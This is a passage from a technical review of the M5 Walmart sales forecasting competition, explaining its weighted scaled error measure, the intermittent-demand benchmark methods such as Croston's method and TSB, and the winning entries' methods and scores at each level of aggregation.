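Forecaster 1 has an error of 0.60 on product A and 0.90 on product B, while forecaster 2 has errors of 0.90 and 0.80. With equal weights, forecaster 1 wins with an average error of 0.75, against 0.85 for forecaster 2. With dollar weights, product A counts for 20% and product B for 80%. Forecaster 2 then wins with an error of 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82, against 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.84 for forecaster 1.

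The M5 would also have scored the two products' combined sales, as a second level carrying half the total weight. If the errors on the two products are unbiased and independent, and so are the daily changes in sales, the RMSSE on combined sales is 0.65 for forecaster 1 and 0.89 for forecaster 2. Their overall scores are then 0.74 and 0.85, so forecaster 1 ranks ahead of forecaster 2 instead of behind.

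Forecaster 1 does well on the combined series because that series adds up units, and most of the units are product A. The M5 also added up units at all its higher levels, so a bottle of water counted as much as a power drill in the company's total sales. The dollar weights only set how much each series counted relative to others at the same level, so they had no effect at level 1, which has only one series.

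### Why the upper levels count for more than their weight

Since nine of the twelve levels are broad groupings, a forecaster might expect levels 10 to 12 to decide a quarter of the ranking. In practice they can decide much less. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, trained several models on the M5 data and scored them level by level. Two of the models used boosted trees on the bottom-level series and then summed the forecasts. The recursive model forecast one day ahead and fed each forecast back in to predict the next day, while the direct model forecast all 28 days without this step. These are their WRMSSE scores on the M5's test period:

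| Level | Recursive model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (company) | 0.537 | 0.188 |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.660 | 0.566 |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.660 | 0.510 |

The recursive model was better than the direct model by 0.005 at level 12, but the direct model was better by 0.349 at level 1, a difference that counts about seventy times as much in the overall score. Forecasters can't predict most of the daily variation in one product's sales, so their scores at level 12 are close together. Adding up thousands of products removes much of this chance variation, so scores at the top levels can differ more between good and bad models. Ma and Fildes found that their models ranked much the same overall as they did at the top levels.

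Large gains on individual items can still outweigh losses at higher levels of aggregation. *AME-TS* (2026), a paper on a pretrained forecaster of the same name, reports that the model averaged a WRMSSE of 0.506 after further training on M5 data, against 0.520 for the M5 winner. The model did worse than the winner at some higher levels, but its scores for individual items were 13% to 22% lower.

To do well at the upper levels, a forecaster needs errors that cancel out when the forecasts are summed. In Ma and Fildes's formula, the mean squared error of a sum is the sum of the individual products' mean squared errors plus a term for how far their errors go in the same direction. Training a model only on bottom-level errors leaves out the second term.

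Suppose that all 30,490 bottom-level series behaved like the example product, independently of one another, and a forecaster submitted 1.0 instead of the correct mean of 0.9 for each. At the bottom level, the RMSE would rise only from 1.513 to 1.517. At the company level, the forecast would be 3,049 units too high every day, and the RMSE would rise from 264 to 3,060. Real sales in different shops rise and fall together, which makes the denominator at level 1 larger and the effect of the bias smaller than in this example. But a small bias shared by all products still raises WRMSSE much more than it raises an average of bottom-level errors.

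This also addresses a weakness of squared errors on very sparse series, where a forecast of zero can beat serious methods, as it did on the Royal Air Force's spare parts. In the M5, a team that submitted zero for every product would also have forecast zero total sales for the ten Walmart stores, and would have scored very badly at levels 1 to 9.

### How the earlier M competitions combined errors

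The organisers of the first three M competitions calculated several error measures for each series and horizon, and weighted the errors equally when averaging them. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) describes how the M1 compared 21 methods in this way, with separate results for different types of data and horizons. Readers could choose the measure they cared about, but there was no single score or overall winner.

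The M4 needed a winner, and its organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average, or OWA. They averaged each method's sMAPE and MASE over all 100,000 series, with the same weight for each series, and compared both averages with those of a benchmark called Naive2, which repeats the last observed value after adjusting for the season:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE of the method / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE of the method / MASE of Naive2)

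Naive2 always has an OWA of 1, and lower values are better. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives the example of a method with an sMAPE of 12.65% and a MASE of 1.63, compared with 13.56% and 1.91 for Naive2. The ratios are 0.93 and 0.85, which give an OWA of 0.89, so the method is about 11% more accurate than Naive2.

Dividing by Naive2's errors makes the percentage error and the scaled error comparable, so the organisers could average them. This worked on the M4's data because the organisers had prepared the dataset to exclude zeros and values close to zero, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes.

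The M4's measure, the OWA, would have favoured forecasts of zero on the M5's data. Across many products like the example product, if 0/0 counts as a perfect forecast, the benchmark, Naive2, has an sMAPE of 106% and a MASE of 1. A forecast of zero has an sMAPE of 80% and a MASE of 0.67, which gives an OWA of 0.71, or 29% better than the benchmark. A forecast of the correct mean, 0.9, has an sMAPE of 144% and a MASE of 0.81, which gives an OWA of 1.08, or 8% worse than the benchmark.

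### The organisers' reasons

Makridakis and colleagues give two reasons for preferring RMSSE. First, forecasts close to zero score well on absolute error when a series is sparse, but the organisers wanted forecasts of average sales. Second, percentage errors can lead to division by zero, and so can relative errors, which divide by a benchmark's error on the same days. That error can be zero if a product does not sell for a month. The organisers largely followed Gneiting's advice by naming average sales as the target and scoring squared errors, although averaging square roots shifts the best-scoring forecast slightly away from the average.

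The organizers chose dollar weights because they wanted to find methods useful to a retailer, who cares most about the products that bring in the most money. They also thought a suitable method must be accurate at every level. They argued that the levels should have equal weight because a product's dollar sales over all three states equal its dollar sales over all ten stores, so each level represents the same money, and because the M5 did not focus on a particular decision.

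The argument about money explains why equal weights are tidy, but not why there are twelve levels. The organisers chose to score every combination of place and product group they could form from the data. This choice also affected how much each level counted. If they had scored only levels 1, 10, 11 and 12, the same argument would have given the bottom level a quarter of the score instead of a twelfth.

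### Objections to the weights

Hewamalage and colleagues object that dollar weights undo the scaling and make a few series decisive again. To test this, they split the bottom-level series at random into two halves, ranked the M5's 50 best entries on each half, and repeated this for 76 splits. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.56 with WRMSSE, 0.70 when they removed the dollar weights but still weighted each level equally, and 0.99 when they weighted all 42,840 series equally.

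The scoring behind the last figure gives the company's total sales almost no weight, because 99.6% of the series are at levels 10 to 12. A stable ranking is also not necessarily useful, since, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, sorting the methods by name would be perfectly stable. Still, a correlation of 0.56 between two halves of the same dataset is low for a contest whose prizewinners are separated by small margins.

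They looked for a compromise by scoring only levels 1 and 12 and varying the weight of level 1. The ranking of the 50 best entries stayed nearly as stable as with level 12 alone until that weight reached about 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the two levels were weighted equally. They estimate that even at 0.05, the company total (level 1) counts about 1,500 times as much as an average bottom-level series.

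They also suggest applying the dollar weights to the plain MAE, which they say can be read as an error in dollars. Weighting by price would give an error in dollars, but their weight is price times units sold, so volume counts twice. Suppose two products cost $1 each, one sells 100 units a day and the other 10, and the forecasts miss by 10 units and 1 unit. The errors are worth $10 and $1, but the first counts 100 times as much as the second. An absolute error would also bring back the reward for forecasting zero, at least at the bottom level.

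Some later researchers have kept the error measure but dropped the weights. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses RMSSE without revenue weights because they can distort the results and because a car maker planning production needs to know how many cars it will sell, whatever their price. This objection concerns a different business and doesn't show that the weights were wrong for Walmart.

Because the weights are based on 28 days of sales, a promotion in that window can inflate a product's weight. A product that normally sells 3 units a day at $5 brings in $420 over 28 days. If a two-week price cut to $4 raises sales to 11 units a day, it brings in $826, and its weight nearly doubles for the test period, when the promotion may be over. A seasonal product that sold nothing in the window gets a weight of zero at the bottom level, even if its season starts the next day.

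The weights also apply to one particular month, which complicates later tests on other months. For this reason, *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on open-source forecasting software, tests methods on three 28-day periods of the M5 data but reports WRMSSE for only the last. Researchers can calculate new weights from the 28 days before each period, but the scores then no longer use the competition's weights. If a dataset has no prices, they must replace the dollar weights. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) uses unit sales as weights for the grocery chain Favorita. In the two-product example, weighting by unit sales would raise product A's weight from 20% to 83%, and forecaster 1 would win with a score of 0.65 against 0.88.

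The equal weighting of levels is harder to defend when a forecast serves a particular decision. Shops reorder single products, and Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, calls level 12 the most relevant for replenishing stores. Ma and Fildes point out that it accounts for only a twelfth of the score. A finance department planning next month's revenue would look at level 1 and would want a forecast in dollars, which the M5 did not score at any level. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* reports the average over all levels and separate scores for two of them: single products in single stores, where the retailer decides on orders and promotions, and the whole chain, which matters for the financial plan.

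## The benchmark methods and how they work

The winner of the M5 had a WRMSSE of 0.520, which is hard to interpret without the scores of simple methods on the same data. The organisers ran 24 benchmarks, made up of sixteen statistical methods, four machine learning methods and four averages of other benchmarks. They chose popular methods that were easy to use and needed little computation. The next table gives the formulas of the nine simplest.

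| Method | Forecast for one product |
|---|---|
| Naive | Sales on the last day |
| Seasonal naive | Sales on the same weekday of the last week |
| Moving average | Mean sales over the last k days |
| Simple exponential smoothing (SES) | Level, where new level = α × sales + (1 − α) × old level |
| Croston's method | Size / interval |
| SBA (Syntetos-Boylan Approximation) | (1 − α/2) × size / interval |
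| TSB (Teunter-Syntetos-Babai) | Probability × size |
| ADIDA | Smoothed sales per block of days / days in a block |
| iMAPA | Average of such forecasts for several block lengths |

Except for the seasonal naive method, all of them produce one number per product and repeat it for all 28 days of the horizon.

### Copying or averaging past sales

Hewamalage and colleagues point out in their guide for data scientists that the naive forecast is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. Daily sales of one product rarely behave like that. If sales are independent from day to day and have a variance of V, forecasting the mean gives an expected MSE of V. The naive forecast gives 2V, because the value it copies varies as much as the value it predicts. Its RMSE is therefore √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. In the M5, for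 single products in single stores, the naive method scored 1.253 and the moving average 0.938, a ratio of 1.34.

For total sales, the naive method also missed the weekly pattern. The last day before the test period was Sunday, 22 May 2016, so the method used that Sunday's sales as its forecast for every day of the next four weeks. The seasonal naive method keeps the weekly pattern by repeating the last week of data four times, but it still copies the chance variation of single days.

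The moving average and simple exponential smoothing (SES) reduce variation by averaging past demand. For each product, the M5 organisers chose a moving-average window of 2 to 14 days and an SES smoothing constant, α, between 0.1 and 0.3, keeping the settings with the lowest MSE on the training data. With an α of 0.1, SES gives the last three days weights of 10%, 9% and 8.1%.

The SES forecast is highest just after a sale, when a storekeeper is most likely to reorder, which is a drawback for stock control. Suppose a product sells 3 units every third day, an average of 1 a day. With an α of 0.2, the SES forecast settles at 1.23 after each sale and falls to 0.98 and then 0.79 before the next one. The review *Forecasting* (2020) traces this "issue point" bias to a 1972 paper by J. D. Croston, who proposed a remedy.

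### Croston's method and its corrections

Croston's method smooths the size of sales and the interval between them separately, and updates both only when a sale occurs:

new size = α × latest sale + (1 − α) × old size

new interval = α × periods since the previous sale + (1 − α) × old interval

forecast = size / interval

For the product that sells 3 units every third day, the size and the interval are both 3, so the forecast is always 1.

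When the intervals are random, however, the method's forecasts are too high on average. Suppose the true size and the true average interval are both 3, but the smoothed interval is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The forecast is then 1.5 or 0.75, which averages 1.125 instead of 1, because underestimating the interval by 1 raises the forecast more than overestimating it by 1 lowers it. Syntetos and Boylan (2005), in *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, tested a corrected version, now called SBA, which multiplies Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2.

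Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, give an approximate formula for the bias of Croston's method. As a share of mean sales, it is α/(2 − α) × (1 − 1/average interval). With an α of 0.2, this gives the following biases:

| Average interval between sales | Croston's method | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 periods | +1.9% | −8.3% |
| 2 periods | +5.6% | −5.0% |
| 3 periods | +7.4% | −3.3% |
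| 10 periods | +10.0% | −1.0% |

SBA works well for products that sell rarely, but it overcorrects for those that sell in most periods. Teunter and Sani show in *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method* (2009) that SBA's negative bias can be larger than the positive bias it was meant to remove. Another variant by Syntetos also subtracts α/2 from the interval, which removes the bias for products that sell in every period. Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues note in *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) that this variant's forecasts vary slightly more.

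Croston's method is also theoretically inconsistent, because it assumes that the average demand size and interval stay constant but estimates them with exponential smoothing, which suits averages that drift. If they were constant, a plain average of all past values would be best. Babai and colleagues defend the smoothing because demand for a product with few sales could change slowly for years before anyone could detect it in the data, and a smoothed estimate at least follows such changes.

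### When a product stops selling

Croston's method does not change its forecast until the next sale. If that sale never comes, the forecast stays the same forever. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, cite a petrochemical company where 54% of the parts in stock had seen no demand for five years. Their method, TSB, replaces the interval with the probability of a sale, which it can update in every period:

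new probability = β × (1 if the product sold, otherwise 0) + (1 − β) × old probability

The next table shows the three methods applied to the invented series from the first section (0, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0), followed by 28 periods without sales and a sale of 2 units in period 41. All three methods start after the first sale, with a size of 2, an interval of 2 and a probability of 0.5. The smoothing constants are 0.2 for size and interval and 0.1 for the probability. TSB needs a smaller constant for the probability because it updates the probability more often than Croston's method updates the interval. Babai and colleagues show that TSB adapts about as fast as Croston's method when this constant equals Croston's constant divided by the average interval.

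| Period | Sales | Size | Interval | Croston | SBA | Probability | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
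| 8 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 0 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 41 | 2 | 1.97 | 7.96 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

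The three forecasts stay fairly close up to period 12. At period 40, Croston's method still forecasts 22.5 units over the next 28 periods and SBA forecasts 20.3, while TSB forecasts 1.1. When the product sells again in period 41, Croston's forecast drops from 0.80 to 0.25 units per period, because the method updates its estimate of the interval between sales only when a sale occurs. TSB's forecast rises from 0.04 to 0.23.

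Users of Croston's method have to add their own rules for such cases. One inventory company, which worked with a researcher who co-wrote the 2013 paper on hyperbolic smoothing, set the forecast to zero after two years without demand. The paper's method lowers the forecast more slowly than TSB does, and would give 0.375 in period 40. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (2014) proposes a forecast that declines in a straight line.

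TSB's faster reaction helps only if demand has stopped. Shop data record sales, so a run of zeros can also mean the shelf was empty. If sales then resume at the old rate, Croston's unchanged forecast would have been better. Even on car parts with falling demand, Babai and colleagues did not find TSB considerably more accurate than Croston's method.

TSB and SES give identical forecasts if every sale is for the same number of units and both methods use the same starting value and constant. In the example, SES with an α of 0.1 and a starting value of 1 forecasts 0.75 after period 12, and TSB forecasts 0.76. Like SES, TSB therefore tends to forecast too much just after a sale, although it is unbiased over all periods.

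### Forecasting blocks of days

ADIDA, the Aggregate-Disaggregate Intermittent Demand Approach, removes most zeros by adding up sales over blocks of equal length. It forecasts the next block and divides the result by the number of days in a block. In the M5, the organisers set the block length to the product's average interval and used SES for the forecast. The example series has an average interval of 3, and its blocks are 2, 3, 1 and 2. SES with an α of 0.2, starting at 2, forecasts 1.97 units for the next block, or 0.66 per period, compared with the series' actual average of 0.67.

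*Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series* (2020) notes that the inventors of ADIDA left open how long the blocks should be. iMAPA, the Intermittent Multiple Aggregation Prediction Algorithm, avoids choosing one length by using every length from one day to the product's longest interval and averaging the forecasts. In the example, lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 days give forecasts of 0.59, 0.76, 0.66 and 0.59, which average 0.65.

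### Automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA

SES is the simplest member of a family of methods that can also include a trend and a seasonal pattern. For daily sales with a weekly pattern, one member of the family works like this:

forecast = level + weekday effect

new level = α × (sales − weekday effect) + (1 − α) × old level

new weekday effect = γ × (sales − old level) + (1 − γ) × old weekday effect

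An algorithm tries the members of the family on each series and picks one using an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit to past data and penalises extra parameters. The M5 organisers did the same with ARIMA models, which forecast from recent values and recent forecast errors. A simple ARIMA forecast is a constant plus φ times yesterday's sales plus θ times yesterday's error, where φ and θ are estimated from the series.

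They ran both methods in two ways. In the bottom-up versions, called ES_bu and ARIMA_bu, the algorithm chose a model for each of the 30,490 product-store series, and the organisers summed the forecasts. In the top-down versions, ES_td and ARIMA_td, it chose one model for the company's total sales, which the organisers then shared out:

product forecast = total forecast × (product's units in the last 28 days / total units in the last 28 days)

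Top-down forecasts give every product the same weekly pattern. ESX and ARIMAX are top-down versions that also use event days.

Three of the four combined benchmarks are simple averages of these forecasts: ES_bu with ARIMA_bu, ES_td with ARIMA_td, and ES_td with ES_bu. The fourth averages two neural networks. Averaging helps because of an identity that holds for any two forecasts f₁ and f₂ of the same outcome:

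squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (f₁ − f₂)² / 4

The MSE of an average of two forecasts is never higher than the mean of their separate MSEs. If the two forecasts are about equally accurate but often differ, their average has a lower MSE than either one.

### The benchmark scores

Makridakis and colleagues report these WRMSSE scores for the 24 benchmarks, here in order of the overall score:

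| Benchmark | Level 1 (company) | Level 9 (store and department) | Level 12 (product and store) | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES_bu | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| ESX | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| Average of ES_td and ES_bu | 0.444 | 0.743 | 0.905 | 0.682 |
| ARIMAX | 0.374 | 0.787 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
| ES_td | 0.470 | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| Average of ES_bu and ARIMA_bu | 0.522 | 0.771 | 0.907 | 0.723 |
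| Average of ES_td and ARIMA_td | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| ARIMA_td | 0.615 | 0.856 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| ARIMA_bu | 0.829 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Average of local and global neural networks | 0.886 | 0.986 | 0.921 | 0.953 |
| ADIDA | 0.902 | 0.982 | 0.922 | 0.955 |
| Moving average | 0.891 | 0.988 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Croston | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
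| SBA | 0.902 | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.957 |
| Croston, optimised | 0.902 | 0.985 | 0.928 | 0.958 |
| iMAPA | 0.909 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| TSB | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| Neural network, global | 0.882 | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| SES | 0.921 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Neural network, local | 0.892 | 1.026 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| Random forest, local | 0.960 | 1.057 | 0.940 | 1.010 |
| Random forest, global | 1.062 | 1.089 | 0.932 | 1.065 |
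| Naive | 1.967 | 1.764 | 1.253 | 1.752 |

A random forest averages many decision trees. The local models, unlike the global ones, are each fitted to a single series.

At level 12, the specialist methods for intermittent demand (Croston's method and its variants, ADIDA and iMAPA) score between 0.919 and 0.928, at most 2% better than a moving average. Tuning the constants of Croston's method for each product made no real difference (0.928 against 0.926). Babai and colleagues found that tuning for each part was much worse than using the same constants for all car and aircraft parts, because single parts have too little data.

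The methods' scores differ much more when the products are added up. At level 1, Croston's method scores 0.900, the seasonal naive method 0.560 and ES_bu 0.426. The specialist methods forecast the same sales for Tuesday as for Saturday, and this error does not cancel out in the total because most products share the weekly pattern.

Suppose a store sells exactly 1,000 units every weekday and 1,400 every weekend day. The best flat forecast is the mean, 1,114 units. It misses by 114 on weekdays and by 286 at weekends, so its RMSE is 181. The root mean squared daily change is 214, so the RMSSE is 0.85, close to the 0.89 to 0.92 that the flat methods scored at level 1 of the M5. The seasonal naive method would score 0 in this example.

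The same weekly pattern hardly matters for a single product. If the example product that sells 0.9 units a day followed it, ignoring the pattern would add only 0.02 to an MSE of about 2.3. This also explains how ARIMA_bu can match ES_bu at level 12 (0.917 against 0.915) but have almost twice its error at level 1. The algorithm probably left the weekly pattern out of most of its ARIMA models for single products because the pattern was too weak.

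ES_bu has a better overall WRMSSE than all three benchmarks that average ES with ARIMA or top-down with bottom-up, although the organisers write that these combinations outperformed the individual methods. At level 12, the average of ES_td and ES_bu does outperform them, with the best score of any benchmark (0.905). The averages also did well when the organisers ranked the benchmarks on every series and averaged the ranks. Those average ranks depend mostly on single products, because there are so many of them.

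### How the benchmark sets the headline

The size of the winner's improvement depends on the method used for comparison. The next table also shows an invented entry that scored 0.800.

| Benchmark | WRMSSE | Winner (0.520) | Invented entry (0.800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES_bu | 0.671 | 22% better | 19% worse |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 39% better | 6% better |
| Croston | 0.957 | 46% better | 16% better |
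| Naive | 1.752 | 70% better | 54% better |

A researcher could truthfully report that the hypothetical entry halved the naive method's error and beat the standard method for intermittent demand by 16%, but a retailer already using ES_bu would lose accuracy by switching to that entry.

The share of successful teams also depends on the benchmark. Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the naive method (repeating the last day's sales), 35.8% beat the seasonal naive method and 7.5% beat ES_bu.

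The organisers used ES_bu as the benchmark for their headline figure of 22%. It had the lowest score of all 24 benchmarks on the test period, so it was the strictest choice among the methods they ran. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see papers at leading machine learning conferences, including prizewinning ones, that use misleading benchmarks, such as methods without a seasonal pattern on seasonal data. Croston's method would be such a benchmark on the M5 data, although it seems a natural choice because most of the series are intermittent. ES_bu beats it by 30%, mostly by capturing the weekly pattern.

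Kolassa suspects that the ES_bu benchmark did so well because Walmart runs few promotions, which exponential smoothing cannot predict. The same method might be much easier to beat at a retailer that relies on promotions.

The organisers also point out that the M3 and M4 winners improved on their benchmarks by less than 10%, against 22% in the M5. But the competitions used different benchmarks, error measures and data. The M3 and M4 also did not score forecasts of summed series, on which better methods gained the most in the M5.

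## What the M5 accuracy results show at each level of aggregation

The winning entry in the M5 had an overall error (WRMSSE) 22% lower than that of ES_bu, the best of the organisers' benchmark methods. For single products in single stores, its error was 3% lower. Almost all of its gain came from sales added up over many products, as it did for the other leading entries.

### How many teams beat the benchmarks

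Nearly half of the 5,507 teams beat the naive method, but only 415 (7.5%) beat ES_bu. Of those 415 teams, 249 had an error more than 5% lower than ES_bu's, 106 more than 10% lower, 42 more than 15% lower and five more than 20% lower. Those five teams scored 0.520, 0.528, 0.536, 0.536 and 0.536.

Kolassa suggests 7.5% as a rough estimate of anyone's chance of beating bottom-up exponential smoothing (ES_bu), though he acknowledges that many participants may have lost interest. Many probably did. Makridakis and colleagues report that 2,939 teams submitted forecasts only before June 2020, when the organisers released the last 28 days of training data. If all 415 teams that beat ES_bu were among the other 2,568, they made up 16% of the teams active in the final month.

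Some teams also failed to choose their most accurate forecasts. Each team could enter only one set for the final ranking, and 12.2% of teams would have beaten ES_bu if every team had entered its best set. That figure somewhat overstates the teams' skill, because the best of many sets is partly the best by luck.

### Boosted trees

Four of the five winning entries used LightGBM, a program that builds boosted decision trees. A decision tree groups past days by yes/no questions, such as whether the price was below $3 or the day was a Saturday, and forecasts roughly the average sales of the group that the new day falls into. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained on the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose the trees so far forecast 0.9 units for every day, but sales on Saturdays averaged 1.2. The next tree can pick out Saturdays and add part of the missing 0.3 units, and later trees add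 more.

Because trees forecast averages of past values, they cannot forecast sales far above anything in their training data. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) tested this on monthly M5 sales. The total for all products was 113 times as large as the largest individual series, and a tree model trained on the individual series forecast a total about 500 times too low. The winning teams avoided the problem by forecasting each product in each store and summing the results.

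### The winner's 220 models

YeonJun In, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won the contest. He grouped the 30,490 product-store series in three ways: by store (10 groups), by store and category (30 groups), and by store and department (70 groups). For each group he trained a recursive model, which forecasts one day and uses the result to forecast the next, and a direct model, which doesn't use earlier forecasts. This made 220 models, six of which covered each series. He submitted the simple average of those six forecasts. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) describes the approach in more detail.

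In chose this design after testing his models on the last four 28-day periods of the training data. The recursive models were more accurate on average, but their errors varied more from one period to the next, so he combined them with the direct ones. Ma and Fildes later ran his code and scored each of the six models separately on the M5's test period:

| Model | Level 1 (company) | Level 9 (store and department) | Level 12 (product and store) | All levels |
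|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, by store | 0.540 | 0.668 | 0.866 | 0.667 |
| Recursive, by store and category | 0.337 | 0.616 | 0.869 | 0.579 |
| Recursive, by store and department | 0.247 | 0.601 | 0.872 | 0.548 |
| Direct, by store | 0.208 | 0.587 | 0.876 | 0.525 |
| Direct, by store and category | 0.263 | 0.601 | 0.878 | 0.547 |
| Direct, by store and department | 0.390 | 0.626 | 0.881 | 0.599 |
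| Average of the six forecasts | 0.201 | 0.572 | 0.866 | 0.518 |

The recursive model trained by store was the best of the six at level 12 and the worst at level 1. At level 12, all six scores lie within 2% of each other. At level 1, they average 0.331, but the averaged forecast scores 0.201, better than any single model. Some models probably forecast too much for the whole company and others too little, so their errors partly cancelled out. (Ma and Fildes's level 12 scores are slightly lower than the organisers', who give the winner 0.884.)

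### The Tweedie loss

The Tweedie loss, which In used to train his models, is based on a family of probability distributions. With the distributions used here, we can picture a day's sales as the total bought by a random number of customers, each of whom buys a random positive amount. If no customer comes, sales are exactly zero. The distribution therefore combines a high probability of zero with a long tail of large values, like the sales of most M5 products.

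A setting called the power, here between 1 and 2, determines how fast the variance grows with the mean. With a power of 1.5, the loss for actual sales y and a forecast f is:

loss = 2y / √f + 2√f

The first term penalises forecasts that are too low, and the second those that are too high. For the example product, which sells 0.9 units a day on average, the expected loss is 3.79 for a forecast of 0.9, 3.96 for 0.5 and 6.32 for 0.1. The loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, so a model can't do well by forecasting zero for a product that sometimes sells. The mean always has the lowest expected loss, which suits a contest that scores squared errors.

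Minimizing squared error also produces forecasts of the mean, but it lets fast sellers dominate the training. Suppose one product averages 1 unit a day and another averages 100, and both forecasts are 10% too high. This raises the expected squared error by 0.01 for the slow seller and by 100 for the fast one, or 10,000 times as much. With the Tweedie loss and a power of 1.5, the increase is only 10 times as large for the fast seller, so the trees also learn from slow sellers.

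The Tweedie loss was not essential, however, since the runner-up used a modified squared error.

### The other four winning entries

Matthias Anderer, who came second, trained his LightGBM models by store, using prices, the calendar and events but no past sales. To get the overall level of sales right, he also forecast the company's total with N-BEATS, a neural network for time series, trained on past sales alone. When training the LightGBM models, he used a constant to scale the penalty for forecasts that were too low, and chose the constant that brought the summed product forecasts closest to the N-BEATS total (Anderer and Li, 2021, *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*).

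The best multiplier was 0.95. It lowers the best forecast for the example product from 0.90 to 0.87 units, because forecasting too little carries a slightly smaller penalty than forecasting too much. Anderer averaged the forecasts from five multipliers between 0.90 and 0.99. The organisers describe the multipliers as adjustments to finished forecasts, but Anderer and Li describe them as part of the training.

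Anderer's N-BEATS forecasts were less accurate than the submission they guided. Ma and Fildes score them at 0.344 at the company level, against 0.186 for the submission. The submission's good result at that level may therefore owe something to luck. For the 28 days before the test period, the best constant would have been 1.16, which raises forecasts instead of lowering them.

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third with the only winning entry that used no decision trees. They averaged the forecasts of 43 recurrent neural networks, which read a series day by day and keep a running memory of it. The networks forecast recursively, and Jeon and Seong modified the Tweedie loss to train them on sampled predictions instead of actual sales. They used about 100 inputs, including prices, events and runs of days without sales, and tested the networks on the last fourteen 28-day periods.

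Masanori Miyahara finished fourth with 40 LightGBM models trained with the Tweedie loss, one for each store and each week of the horizon. Alan Lahoud finished fifth with one recursive LightGBM model for each of the seven departments, trained with the Poisson loss, which is the Tweedie loss with a power of 1. He then scaled the forecasts so that each department's forecast daily sales in each store matched its average over the previous four weeks. If his models forecast 950 units a day for a department that had been selling 1,000, he raised all its product forecasts by about 5%.

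### The scores at each level

The organisers give these WRMSSE scores for ES_bu and the five winning entries. The last column shows the best score among the top 50 teams, with that team's overall rank.

| Level | ES_bu | In | Anderer | Jeon and Seong | Miyahara | Lahoud | Best of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (company) | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.213 | 0.162 (28th) |
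| 2 (state) | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.324 | 0.294 (2nd) |
| 3 (store) | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.418 | 0.414 | 0.400 (1st) |
| 4 (category) | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.308 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.246 (2nd) |
| 5 (department) | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.397 | 0.377 | 0.361 | 0.349 (2nd) |
| 6 (state and category) | 0.577 | 0.390 | 0.381 | 0.405 | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.381 (2nd) |
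| 7 (state and department) | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.494 | 0.474 (1st) |
| 8 (store and category) | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.490 | 0.503 | 0.480 (1st) |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.579 | 0.595 | 0.573 (1st) |
| 10 (product) | 1.012 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.950 (3rd) |
| 11 (product and state) | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.917 (3rd) |
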